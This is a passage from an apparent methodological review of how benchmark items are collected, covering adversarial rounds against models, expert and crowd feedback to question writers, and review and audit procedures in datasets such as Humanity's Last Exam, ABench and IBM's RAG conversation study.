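*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* comes closest. The researchers ran three collections side by side for 20 rounds. One group of writers faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round, one faced the original model throughout, and one wrote without a model. In each round, each group wrote 550 sentences that either did or didn't follow from one of the same ten passages. Nobody could write for more than one group, but the researchers don't say that they assigned writers to groups at random.

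The writers' success rate stayed roughly level for all 20 rounds against the fixed model but declined against the updated one. Both groups had the same amount of time to improve, so the retraining very likely caused the decline. The level rate also suggests that the fixed-model group as a whole didn't get much better at defeating its target, though individuals may still have improved, because the group's membership changed. Its 104 workers wrote about 106 sentences each on average, and the researchers attribute the variation between rounds to differences in workers' success rates.

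The sentences written against the updated model also became steadily more grammatically complex, while complexity hardly changed in the other two groups. This comparison shows that the items became harder in response to the model, not through time and practice alone.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences kept after validation, of 11,000 | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
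| Different word pairs used | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the nearest other sentence (lower is more varied) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model shown only the sentence | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy from always choosing the commoner label | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |

Writers working with the updated model produced the most varied sentences, but the differences were modest and validators rejected more of these sentences. Having a model reduced artefacts, but updating it brought no clear further reduction. A separate model that never saw the passage did about as well on the updated-model sentences as on the fixed-model ones. Labels were slightly better balanced in the updated-model group, so a blind guess was right less often there. The model that never saw the passage beat a blind guess by about 17 points on sentences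 written with no model, 13 on those written with the fixed model and 15 on those written with the updated one.

To test the sentences as training data, the researchers and some colleagues wrote a separate set of about 1,000 items on the same ten passages, without a model to defeat. People scored 93.2% on it. For the first four rounds, training on the sentences written without a model gave the best results. By the twentieth round the order had reversed. The model trained on the updated-model sentences scored 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than the one trained on sentences written without a model, which implies that the second model scored about 79%. The fixed-model group scored in between, and all the differences were statistically significant. The adversarial sentences cost about twice as much each, so anyone who can afford only a few rounds would do better with sentences written without a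 model.

### The randomised study that found little benefit

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) had reached a less favourable conclusion a year earlier in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write reading comprehension questions against one of two models, BERT or ELECTRA, or with no model. The crowdworkers wrote more than 150,000 questions about the same 10,000 passages. The researchers trained models on sets with the same number of questions from each passage, so that neither topic nor quantity could explain a difference.

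Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions but hurt their performance on most other material. On the set that Bartolo and colleagues had collected against RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time after training on questions that BERT had got wrong, and 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. On nine of twelve datasets from other sources, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones, and on six the difference was more than ten points.

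Questions that the model had got wrong were worse training material than a random selection of all the same writers' questions. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, BERT scored 23.5% after training only on questions the model had got wrong, 30.3% after training on the random selection and 35.1% after training on ordinary questions. Faulty items may be part of the reason. Kaushik and colleagues paid a bonus for every question the model got wrong, without waiting for validation, and had only about a fifth of the questions checked, so the questions it got wrong would contain more than their share of bad reference answers. A narrower range of questions could also have lowered the scores. Kaushik and colleagues found that writers avoided questions about dates and people, which the models probably answered well.

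The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, and their adversarial training set for BERT had about three questions per passage. The 20-round study ended with around 700 items per passage, and in its early rounds ordinary data also gave better results than adversarial data. Its final test used new items about the passages the models had trained on, whereas Kaushik and colleagues tested on unfamiliar material. On two outside datasets, the final models from all three groups in the 20-round study performed about equally. The evidence therefore favours many model rounds for training models to master a small, fixed body of text, but gives little reason to expect a benefit on other text.

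Both studies measure how useful the questions are for training, not as a test. A set of questions can reveal real weaknesses in a model and still be poor training data.

### A mathematical limit on repeated rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* how much repeated rounds can achieve in principle. Their idealised version of the procedure has three steps.

1. Train a model on the current data. It is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of that data.
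2. Have writers find the model's errors. The theory assumes that they sample all of them evenly, which real writers can't do.
3. Mix those errors with the earlier data and repeat.

If training were perfect (*ε* = 0), no model would repeat a mistake that writers had already found in an earlier model. No two models would then share an error, so at least two of any three would be right on every case, and their majority vote would never be wrong.

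With imperfect training, the vote of three models has an error of order *ε*², as long as the starting data resembles the cases of interest. If *ε* is 5%, the error is about 0.25%, up to a constant factor. Shirali and colleagues prove that for some problems, further rounds never reduce the error below order *ε*², because new errors crowd out the old data and models lose what they had learned. The proof concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with the steady gains in the 20-round study.

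The result on wrong labels matters more for test makers. As a model improves, wrong reference answers account for a growing share of its recorded errors. Writers who collect those errors fill the next round with mislabelled items, so the data represents the original material less well with each round.

### Panels of models in 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 check new questions against several current models. For *WorldBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about images, writers had to test each question on four models and show that at least one got it wrong. They also had to explain any correct answer that might look like a mistake. Using several models makes it harder for writers to exploit the quirks of one, and it doesn't require retraining any model.

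In *ARCH-B* (2026), questions that were harder for such a panel were also harder for other models. The paper grouped questions by how many of four screening models had answered them correctly, then tested models that had played no part in the screening. These scored 29% on the 33 questions that no screening model had answered correctly, 41% on the 77 that one had, and 59% on the 244 that two had. But wrong reference answers could produce the same pattern, and only human answers can rule that out.

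## Rounds in which experts grade the writers and send feedback

Organisers can also try to improve the writers instead of changing the model. They grade a batch of items, give each writer feedback, and often drop the weakest writers before the next batch. This last step is called requalification because writers have to earn their place again each time.

Few dataset makers report doing any of this. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of papers that introduced datasets, found explicit mention of feedback to annotators in only 8% of cases and of training in 18%. More projects probably did both without reporting it. The main controlled test of feedback rounds for item writers is the randomised trial by Nangia and colleagues.

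### Four groups of writers

The trial ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Writers had to live in the US, the UK or Canada and have at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rating of 98% or more. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups and collected the four sets of items in parallel.

In every group, the writer's basic task was to read a passage from a collection that includes letters, telephone conversations, travel writing, magazine articles and fiction, and to write two questions about it, each with four answer options. The instructions asked for exactly one correct option, little overlap in wording between the options and the passage, and wrong options that would look plausible to someone who hadn't read the passage carefully.

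- The baseline group did only this.
- The justification group also explained each question in one to three sentences, covering the reasoning it required and what made it challenging.
- The expert-feedback group first went through a tutorial and three small practice rounds, with experts grading the work.
- The crowd-feedback group went through the same stages, but fellow writers did most of the grading.

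These writers had to imagine a careless human reader as their opponent. They had no target model, and nobody told them how models answer questions. The trial therefore tests whether training people to write questions that demand close reading also makes the questions harder for models.

### The tutorial, the grades and the messages

The tutorial began with two quizzes of four steps each. In each step, the writer saw a passage with two candidate questions and chose the one that was less ambiguous, more difficult or more creative, or that had better wrong options. Writers learned their results immediately on the first quiz but not on the second, which the researchers used to evaluate them. The writers then wrote two questions for each of two passages, and three experts (the researchers and one colleague) graded them. All three had research experience in language understanding, which is different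 from experience in setting exams.

The graders used a four-part rubric, in the tutorial and in every later round:

| What the grader judged | Possible grades |
|---|---|
| Whether the question is answerable and unambiguous | Yes; no; yes, but with the wrong reference answer |
| How closely someone would need to read the passage | Five levels, from not at all to possibly more than once |
| How creative the question is | Four levels, from not creative to very creative |
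| Whether the wrong options are distracting | Yes; no |

The best 60% of those who finished the tutorial went on to the practice rounds, provided their questions were answerable and unambiguous. After each round, three experts graded at least four questions by each writer and averaged the grades. This took about 30 minutes of expert time per writer. The top 80% continued to the next round and received a bonus of $5, $7 or $10, depending on the round.

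They also received a message that compared their difficulty and creativity scores with the average. It gave the percentage of their questions that had distracting options and the percentage that graders had found ambiguous, quoted any ambiguous ones, and listed their highest-scoring and lowest-scoring questions. Writers had to work out for themselves why one question had scored higher than another.

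### How many writers were left

The percentages multiply to a severe cut:

| Stage | Share kept at this stage | Expected share remaining | Expected writers, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 60% | 60% | 90 |
| First practice round | 80% | 48% | 72 |
| Second practice round | 80% | 38% | 58 |
| Third practice round | 80% | 31% | 46 |

According to Nangia and colleagues, however, only 20% of the 150 people who finished the tutorial qualified for the final round, or 30 writers, not 46. They don't explain the difference. Some writers may have qualified for a round but never taken part, and an absence rate of about 13% in each practice round would account for the difference.

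The 150 people seem to include both feedback groups. If so, only about 15 writers produced each group's final set of roughly 1,600 items, or more than 100 items per writer. The results are then less certain than you would expect from the number of items, because two or three unusually good writers could noticeably change a group's average.

### Harder for models, with less agreement among people

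The researchers discarded the practice items and validated only those from the final round. Expert feedback didn't raise the share of valid items. Validation removed 5.1% of the expert-feedback items and 4.2% of the baseline items, which came from untrained writers. With so few baseline items invalid, there was little room for improvement.

Difficulty did change. RoBERTa answered 88.8% of all valid baseline items correctly and 81.3% of the expert-feedback items, while UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 87.7%. The human–model gaps, in percentage points, come from the sample of items that ten people had answered:

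| Group | Items in sample | RoBERTa gap | UnifiedQA gap | Unanimous items | RoBERTa gap, unanimous | UnifiedQA gap, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 482 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 340 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Justification | 471 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 307 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Crowd feedback | 472 | 11.3 | 4.3 | 277 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Expert feedback | 464 | 12.2 | 3.0 | 271 | 13.9 | 6.7 |

Expert feedback roughly doubled both models' gaps on unanimous items, but only 58% of the items in the expert-feedback sample were unanimous, compared with 71% at baseline. Keeping all items with at least 80% agreement gives intermediate results. On those items, RoBERTa's gap was 13.5 points with expert feedback and 8.4 at baseline, while UnifiedQA's was 5.3 with expert feedback and 3.7 at baseline.

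The doubling overstates what a test maker would gain, because it ignores how many items the filter removed. A more practical measure is the share of all valid items in the sample that were clear failures, meaning that people were unanimous and the model was still wrong. The published accuracies imply about 8.5 clear failures by RoBERTa per 100 expert-feedback items and 5.6 per 100 baseline items. For UnifiedQA, the figures are 4.4 and 2.7. Expert feedback therefore raised the yield by 50% to 60%, still a substantial improvement, but the UnifiedQA figures come from only about 20 errors in one group and 13 in the other.

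The benefit in percentage points was also smaller against the better model. Among unanimous items, expert feedback added 6.9 points to RoBERTa's gap and 3.8 to UnifiedQA's, although it nearly doubled the error rate of both. Doubling the error rate of a model that failed only 1% of baseline items would add one point. Both models are far weaker than those of 2026, and it is unknown whether expert feedback would still double a current model's error rate.

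### What the trained writers did differently

The answer options changed most visibly, averaging 9.1 words in the expert-feedback group and 3.7 in the baseline group. Writers tended to copy one-word and two-word options straight from the passage, but they more often reworded the passage when writing sentence-length options. Trained writers also asked more "why" questions and fewer "who" or "when" questions.

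Writers who received expert feedback did not write more original questions, even though the rubric rewarded creativity. Nangia and colleagues read 200 questions from each group and found that 15% of the expert-feedback questions were generic, compared with 3% at baseline. An example of a generic question is "Which of the following is true?" They concluded that the difficulty probably came more from subtle and distracting options than from complex or original questions. A generic question can be very hard if all four options look plausible.

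The partial-input results give only limited support for expert feedback. Without the question, a model scored 69.9% on baseline items and 52.0% on expert-feedback items, but it also scored only 57.7% on the crowd-feedback group's items and 57.9% on the justification group's. The justification group had no training, feedback or requalification, yet its items showed about two-thirds of the reduction seen with expert feedback. When the model saw the question and options but not the passage, it scored about the same on expert-feedback items (42.8%) as on baseline items (41.9%).

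The harder items also weren't better training material. RoBERTa models trained on one group's items and tested on another's did about equally well regardless of which group wrote the training items, although 1,500 items may be too few to show a difference.

### Written explanations and grading by other writers

Expert time is expensive, so the trial included two substitutes for it. One was to ask writers to explain their questions, so that they would assess their own work. This didn't make the questions reliably harder, and on unanimous items the RoBERTa gap was smaller than at baseline. Nangia and colleagues read 100 of the explanations and found that about 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates. Nearly all of those were trivial, such as saying that the question needed good and deep knowledge. The others were mostly specific and thoughtful. Since writers were paid the same for a pasted sentence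 as for a careful one, the result shows only that asking for explanations doesn't work when writers have no reason to take them seriously.

In the crowd-feedback group, experts graded the tutorial and the first practice round, and promoted the best 20% of writers to be graders. These writers then graded every item from the second and third rounds, except their own. Each item received five grades, and the averages determined which writers continued and what the feedback messages contained.

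The crowd graders agreed with one another much less than the experts did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.65 for the experts). Nangia and colleagues think this noise explains why crowd grading worked less well. Estimates of item difficulty from item response theory give this explanation some support, since the crowd-feedback group's largest gain came between the first and second practice rounds, just after the only round that experts graded. But the first round of feedback might produce the largest gain whoever gives it.

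Noise may not be the whole explanation either, because averaging removes much of it. If alpha roughly measures the reliability of one grader, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* graders:

*kα* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*α*).

For five crowd graders this is 1.65 / 2.32, or 0.71, and for three experts it is 1.95 / 2.30, or 0.85. The averaged crowd grades would thus be less reliable than the experts' grades, but still quite useful. Perhaps the crowd graders consistently rewarded something other than difficulty for models. Human agreement fell as much in the crowd-feedback group as in the expert-feedback group, with people unanimous on 59% of items, but UnifiedQA answered 97.1% of those unanimous items correctly.

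Crowd grading also cost more than expert grading. Before platform fees, an item in the final set cost $5.00 with crowd feedback, $3.76 with expert feedback, $2.00 with explanations and $1.75 at baseline. The expert figure rises to $4.23 after counting the experts' time at the cost of employing a US doctoral student.

Most of the extra cost of expert feedback is a one-time expense. Each writer who reached the final round earned about $120 for six or seven hours of training, and afterwards an item cost $1.75, the same as at baseline. The extra spending came to about $3,200 for the 1,580 expert-feedback items. Each clear failure by RoBERTa therefore cost about $46 with expert feedback and $33 without it, so collecting more baseline items would have been cheaper. If the same writers had produced 10,000 items of the same quality, the cost per failure would have fallen to about $26. These estimates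 leave out validation and the experts' time.

### Did the writers learn, or did the weak ones leave?

Writers in the expert-feedback group also took a tutorial, practised for three rounds, earned bonuses for staying in and knew they could lose the work. Most of them dropped out or failed to qualify. The trial compares this whole package with no package, so its results can't show how much the feedback messages contributed.

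Selection alone could have had a large effect. If writing ability follows a bell curve and the grades measure it perfectly, keeping the best 31% of writers raises average ability by 1.14 standard deviations, even if nobody learns anything. If the grades correlate only 0.7 with ability, the same single cut still raises it by 0.8 standard deviations. Random assignment doesn't rule out this effect, because it made the groups comparable only at the start. The final baseline items came from all kinds of writers, while those in the feedback groups came only from writers who were kept.

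Comparing the practice rounds doesn't help much either, because the set of writers changed after each one. The trial's public repository, *crowdsourcing protocol comparison*, contains the questions from these rounds. If each question had an anonymous code for its writer, comparing the eventual finalists' questions from first round to last would remove the effect of selection, though any improvement could still come from practice rather than the feedback.

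A new trial could separate the effect of feedback from the effect of selection without much extra work. The researchers would grade all the writers, send feedback to a random half and drop nobody. The difference between the two halves would show the effect of the feedback. Within the half that received none, the difference between the best-graded writers and the whole half would show what selection could achieve.

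*More than a Judge* (2026) uses a related design in crowdsourced software testing, where people try out an app and report its faults. Two groups test the same app. One group gets feedback from an AI agent and revises its reports before testing a second app, while the other moves on without feedback. The researchers then compare the groups' first reports on the second app to see whether the feedback carries over to new work, which is also the aim of feedback rounds for item writers. The group with feedback gets some extra practice from revising, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the feedback.

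### Two harder datasets that steered the question types

Nangia and colleagues also used the answers of 90 models to compare their items with two existing datasets, CosmosQA and QuAIL. Both datasets were significantly harder than the expert-feedback items, although neither relied on rounds of expert feedback. The makers of both datasets had told writers what types of question to ask, whereas the trial's instructions left this open. Nangia and colleagues infer that slightly constraining the task can make items harder.

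For *Cosmos QA*, Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) gave writers short personal stories from blogs and encouraged them to ask about the causes of an event, its effects, plausible facts about someone or something, and what would have happened in different circumstances. Writers could also ask other questions. The answers usually aren't stated in the passage. In one example, a blogger needs someone to dress them every morning, and the reader has to infer a physical disability.

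Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues (2020) set stricter requirements for QuAIL in *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering*. Each writer had to produce nine questions per text, one of each type. Three types were about what the text says, five needed some knowledge of the world, such as how long an event probably lasted, and one had to be impossible to answer.

The datasets differ from the trial in several other ways, which weakens the comparison as evidence for prescribing question types. Huang and colleagues drew their test items only from writers who had excelled at the task, so selection may have contributed there too. Some CosmosQA items have "none of the above" as the correct answer, and every QuAIL item offers the option that there is not enough information. The 90 models were trained on RACE, a set of school exam questions that may have included few options like these.

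Making the items difficult also had a drawback in both datasets. On CosmosQA, a BERT model scored 67.1% with the full item and 64.5% without the question. Huang and colleagues explain that there were so few question types that the model could often guess the question from the passage and the options. Steering writers towards a few types of question can therefore introduce an artefact.

In QuAIL, validity and agreement suffered. Rogers and colleagues found problems in 11% of the questions that students had checked by hand and 17% of those checked only by software, usually because more than one option was correct. Agreement between the reference answers and two volunteers was 0.60, lower than for any group in the trial, and fell to 0.32 for questions about duration and 0.25 for unanswerable ones. Part of QuAIL's difficulty for models may come from questions that people disagree on.

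Rogers and colleagues also had a linguist rewrite 556 of the crowdworkers' questions about fiction to add more tempting wrong options and disguise where the answer was. BERT's accuracy fell by 17 points, to 36%, while human agreement stayed almost the same at 0.61. But the linguist had to work on every item, whereas the experts in the trial finished their work before the final round began.

The choice of passages could also explain some of the difference. Both datasets used personal blogs, but the trial didn't. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, later collected questions on passages from seven sources and found almost no relationship between difficulty and a passage's length or readability. They describe the variation between sources as small, but on items with high human agreement, the human–model gap ranged from 11.0 points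 for articles from the magazine *Slate* to 21.1 for children's stories. *Slate* was also one of the ten sources in the trial, so some of the passages Nangia and colleagues used there may have made a large gap harder to achieve.

### Later uses of the procedure

Nobody appears to have replicated the trial. The same research group ran a further comparison in which linguists changed the writing rules between rounds, which is a different intervention. The closest study is by Sugawara and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers. They graded writers with a similar rubric, but only once, on two questions each, and admitted roughly the top half. They then randomly assigned the admitted writers to work with or without a live target model.

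The writers without a model had gone through selection but no feedback rounds. On items with high human agreement, their gap was 8.8 points, close to the 8.4 points for RoBERTa in the trial's baseline group. This is only a slight reason to doubt that selection explains everything in the trial, because keeping half of the writers is much less selective than keeping a fifth, and Sugawara and colleagues averaged over eight models, some of them stronger than RoBERTa. The writers with a live model had a gap of 21.5 points on the same eight models, none of which was the target. A somewhat smaller share of their items was valid, 88.7% against 92.0%.

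In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) adopted feedback rounds for questions about texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Their process differed from the trial's at nearly every step. They gave 37 applicants paid test tasks and hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. The writers completed three rounds and received feedback from validators after each. Only two writers lost their place because of poor work. Two more missed deadlines and two left by choice.

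The validators gave more detailed information than the graders in the trial. Some answered with unlimited time, judged whether the question was clear, estimated how much of the text it required and named the most tempting wrong option. Others answered with only 45 seconds to read the text. Writers earned a $1.20 bonus for each question that the untimed validators found clear and answered correctly but most of the timed validators got wrong. This bonus rewarded validity and difficulty together, whereas the bonuses in the trial depended on a writer's rank.

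The resulting dataset was hard for the models of the time. The best one scored 55.4%, compared with 93.5% for people. Each question cost $9.10. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the difficulty came from the feedback. It may also have come from the writers, who were skilled from the start, and from the texts, which were longer than most models could then process.

Few writers left QuALITY, so it might have shown whether the same people improved from round to round. But the hurried readers, whose accuracy was used to measure difficulty, got better at searching the text. They answered 39.5% of questions correctly in the first round and 58.4% in the last. Questions of constant difficulty would therefore have seemed easier over time, which could have hidden a real improvement by the writers. Giving new hurried readers a few questions saved from the first round alongside questions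 from the last would have avoided this.

*SQuALITY* (2022), a dataset of story summaries, returned to grading by fellow writers. Writers ranked one another's summaries and commented on how to improve them, and the organisers passed on the comments between batches. Reviewers earned bonuses when their rankings matched the combined ranking, while the crowd graders in the trial had received a fixed payment. Such a bonus encourages careful grading, but it also rewards reviewers for predicting the majority's opinion, even when the majority is wrong.

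## Item-by-item revision and the channel through which feedback reaches writers

Item-by-item revision is meant to fix the current item, while feedback rounds are meant to improve the writer's next ones. The writer submits an item with a reference answer and an explanation, a reviewer comments on it, the writer revises it, and someone checks the result. Whether this catches wrong reference answers depends mostly on how that last person checks. If they answer the question without seeing the reference answer, they may find that it is wrong or that another answer is just as good. A checker who reads the question next to the writer's explanation will mostly notice unclear wording, unless they work through the whole solution.

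Revision can also make an item easier for the model. In the invented library example, the writer asked "When does the library open?" while thinking of Saturday. If a reviewer points out the ambiguity and the writer adds "on Saturday", the item becomes valid, but the model may then correctly answer "ten". A revised item therefore needs another attempt by the model and another check by a person.

Several tests of expert knowledge use review in stages. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* cites GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions written by experts, as an earlier example. For Humanity's Last Exam itself, the organisers published the procedure and the results of their own audits, so readers can see where errors got through.

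### The model filter in Humanity's Last Exam

In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors submitted a question, a reference answer, a detailed solution, and their name and affiliation. Models attempted each question before any reviewer saw it. Text questions went to six models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of OpenAI's o1), and questions with an image went to four. GPT-4o also judged whether each response matched the reference answer.

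A short-answer question passed the filter only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. If all six models guess at random on a question with five options, the probability that none of them is right is 0.8⁶, or 26%, and the probability that at most one is right is 66%. The filter would therefore reject about three-quarters of the questions that no model could answer without guessing if it made no allowance for a lucky guess, and it still rejects about a third with the allowance.

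Contributors could change a question after seeing how the models answered. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the contributor to adjust the question, for example by changing the number of options. Contributors therefore made some revisions before any human had commented, guided only by the models' answers.

About 19% of the logged attempts passed the filter by making the models fail. Faulty items make up a much larger share of what passes such a strict filter than of all attempts, as the formula for false successes implies. If 3% of attempts had a wrong reference answer, and all of these registered as model failures, they would make up 16% of the questions sent to reviewers. This is only a rough indication of how much the reviewers had to catch, because many attempts may have been rewordings of the same question.

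### Reviewers with five minutes

The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose questions from their own fields. In the first review round, they graded each question against a rubric and suggested improvements, mainly to give it a single answer that software could check. Only questions rated good or outstanding could be approved in the second round, and about 46% of the questions that had got past the models became candidates.

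Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if this would take more than five minutes. Reviewers were to focus on whether the question followed the guidelines. Five minutes is not long for checking a graduate-level problem in mathematics or chemistry, so review could improve a question's wording without correcting a wrong reference answer. Nobody can calculate how much the comments helped without an error rate for the questions before review.

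The models used as the filter later answered some questions on the finished exam correctly, with GPT-4o scoring 2.7% and o1 scoring 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute this to lucky guesses and to models answering differently on different tries. Reviewers' clarifications may also have made some questions easier.

### What the audits found

Before release, the organisers audited a sample of 200 questions to find common types of imprecise question. These included questions that were too open-ended, questions that depended on rounded numbers, and questions from contributors who had had few accepted. The organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the exam, then audited a new sample of 200. They finally estimated that experts disagreed with the reference answer on 15.4% of the public questions, though with a sample of that size the true figure could plausibly be from 10% to 20%.

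Using contributors' acceptance rates to decide which questions to recheck is a low-effort alternative to requalification. It uses the same information about who writes good items but doesn't require dropping anyone.

The phrase "expert disagreement" needs some caution. The preprint describes the auditors as expert reviewers from leading research universities, while the journal version says they were students at top US universities who solved the questions in full. Solving a question in full is a far better check than spending five minutes on someone else's solution, but a student may lack the specialist knowledge to recognise an unusual answer as correct. When auditors flagged an error, they discussed it with the organisers and the question's writer until they reached consensus. The writer may have known something the auditor didn't, but also had an interest in keeping the question.

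A separate review of questions on biology, chemistry and health found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, which the organisers say is close to what an outside audit had found. They defend the lower figure on three grounds:

- In several cases one reviewer knew of something that settled the matter, such as a decades-old paper, and the others did not.
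- Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up.
- Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the options, and reviewers who didn't know this looked for an answer that was correct without qualification.

These are good reasons not to treat every disputed answer as wrong. But the organisers also describe the answers as "easily verifiable", and an answer that specialists accept only after hearing from its writer hardly fits that description. The third reason also points to a fault in the questions. If a writer wants the most plausible option, the question's wording should make that clear.

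*HLE-Verified*, the independent re-examination, found that 46% of the questions needed repair. That is three times the organisers' figure, but the two rates measure different things, since a question can need repair even if no expert disputes its answer.

Revision continued after publication. The organisers offered rewards for reporting errors, checked each report by hand and consulted the question's writer where appropriate. They also looked for questions that a model could answer with a web search but not without one, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Scores barely changed as a result. The organisers plan a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling, in which items can be corrected or added indefinitely.

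### Returning items in batches

Yang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *ABench*, sent individual items back to their writers and also set a standard for each batch. ABench contains 2,895 open-ended questions in Chinese about values such as justice, health and harmony. Each question gives the model a role, such as doctor or diplomat, and tries to draw it away from the value with a misleading premise or a logical trap. Ten graduate students of political theory wrote the questions, about 300 each. Every batch went through four steps:

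1. A model scored each question from 1 to 3, according to how relevant it was to the value and how ingenious the trap was. It also assessed the reference answer.
2. Three graduate students who work on aligning models with human values reviewed the low-scoring questions closely and spot-checked the others. They looked for weak traps, obscure situations and questions in which the value hardly mattered.
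3. They returned problem items to the writers with specific suggestions.
4. The batch entered the benchmark only if more than 90% of it passed "dual verification", which presumably means both the model's check and the human one.

Someone who writes 300 questions can apply a comment on one batch when writing the next. Pass rates for successive batches would show whether the writers did so, but Yang and colleagues report only the threshold in their account of quality control.

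How strict a 90% threshold is depends on how many items the reviewers check. Suppose, for illustration, they check 20 items at random and accept the batch if at least 19 are sound. They would send back 26% of good batches, where 5% of the items are faulty, and accept 18% of bad ones, where 15% are faulty. A larger sample would separate good batches from bad ones more reliably.

The reviewers' approval is also the only evidence that the questions are valid, because ABench has no human accuracy figure. Most of the 16 models scored below 60 out of 100. But another model had written the scoring criteria from the writers' reference answers, so a low score could mean that a model was misled by the trap or that it took a different, defensible position on the value. Having other people answer a sample of the questions would help distinguish these two cases.

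### Direct and relayed feedback

Organisers who hire an annotation company often can't speak to the writers, so reviewers' comments must reach them indirectly. Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, followed two groups of writers from May 2024 to May 2025 to see how much this matters.

The seven in-house writers worked at IBM, as did the researchers. They could reach the researchers by email, instant message or video call, and got individual replies straight away. The 40 outside writers worked through an annotation company. The researchers met the company's representative once a week and passed on their comments in a batch, and the representative decided how to share them with the writers.

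Both groups wrote conversations to test systems that look up documents before answering. The writer asks a question, the system finds passages, and a model composes an answer from them. The writer then marks which passages are relevant, searches for any that are missing, corrects the answer and asks the next question. Rosenthal and colleagues wanted questions that the model would answer wrongly or incompletely, so they measured difficulty by the number of answers the writer had edited.

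In a pilot, both groups' questions were too easy, so the researchers told them to write questions that drew on more varied passages and that the model couldn't answer properly at the first attempt. They added examples to the instructions, and the writing software began to show hints and a final checklist. The in-house writers also had meetings and a small trial run with live feedback. The shares and per-question figures below were calculated from the published averages.

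| | Outside, pilot | In-house, pilot | Outside, main task | In-house, main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 33 | 53 | 491 | 127 |
| Questions per conversation | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Edited answers per conversation | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Share of answers edited | 28% | 41% | 71% | 92% |
| Different relevant passages per conversation | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |
| Different relevant passages per question | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

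In the main task, the in-house writers' conversations had more than twice as many edited answers as the outside writers' did, but much of that difference arose because the in-house conversations were longer. The share of answers that needed editing was 92% for the in-house writers and 71% for the outside writers, and the in-house writers had also been ahead in the pilot. From the pilot to the main task, the share rose by 52 points in one group and 44 in the other, so most of the improvement occurred regardless of how the feedback reached the writers. The shared instructions, the new hints and practice could all have contributed.

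Two things make these figures less certain. The annotation company had already rejected 309 of the outside group's 800 conversations, so that group's figures leave out much of its weakest work. An edit also doesn't prove that the model made a mistake. The researchers had told writers that answers should need editing, and the software flagged conversations with few edits, so writers had a reason to change answers that were already good enough.

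In the final review, 87% of the in-house conversations passed, compared with 69% of the outside ones. The in-house writers did the reviewing, and Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have preferred their own group's work. Automated comments on conversations with too few edits, too little variety in the passages or missing labels give a partial check on this. Of the outside conversations that the reviewers rejected, 74% had at least one such comment, but so did 60% of those they accepted, so the comments explain only a little of the reviewers' choices. Reviewers could also repair a conversation before accepting it, which may be why 72% of a set of machine-written conversations passed too.

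The groups differed in much more than the feedback channel:

- The in-house writers earned an hourly wage. The outside writers were paid for each accepted conversation, which rewards speed.
- Five of the seven in-house writers had at least five years' experience of annotation. Of the 24 outside writers who answered a survey, 16 had less than three.
- In-house writers reported spending 60 to 75 minutes on a conversation, and outside writers 30 to 45.
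- Six of the seven in-house writers were over 60, while none of the outside writers surveyed was.

Any of the first three could produce longer and more careful conversations even if the feedback were the same. Rosenthal and colleagues say that this was not a controlled study. To isolate the channel's effect, they would have had to randomly assign writers from one company, on the same pay, to direct or relayed feedback.

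The survey gives more specific evidence of what a relayed channel can miss. The researchers asked writers in what order they carried out the steps for each question. The correct order was to fix the passages before editing the answer, since the answer has to be based on them. All seven in-house writers gave this order, but three of the ten outside writers who had each produced more than 100 conversations did not. Those three had apparently misunderstood the task for a long time without anyone noticing. Differences in experience or instructions could also explain the difference between the groups, but a short conversation would probably have revealed the mistake.

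Direct contact also helped the researchers improve the instructions. The in-house writers' questions showed them what was confusing, and they revised the guidelines and videos for the outside group, which had sent no comments on the materials. The researchers suggest that hints in the software can replace some of the missing contact, but the outside writers, who presumably needed the hints more, valued them less. When rating from 1 to 5 how much quality would suffer without the hints, the outside group averaged 2.9 and the in-house group 4.3.

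### Controlled evidence on feedback to writers

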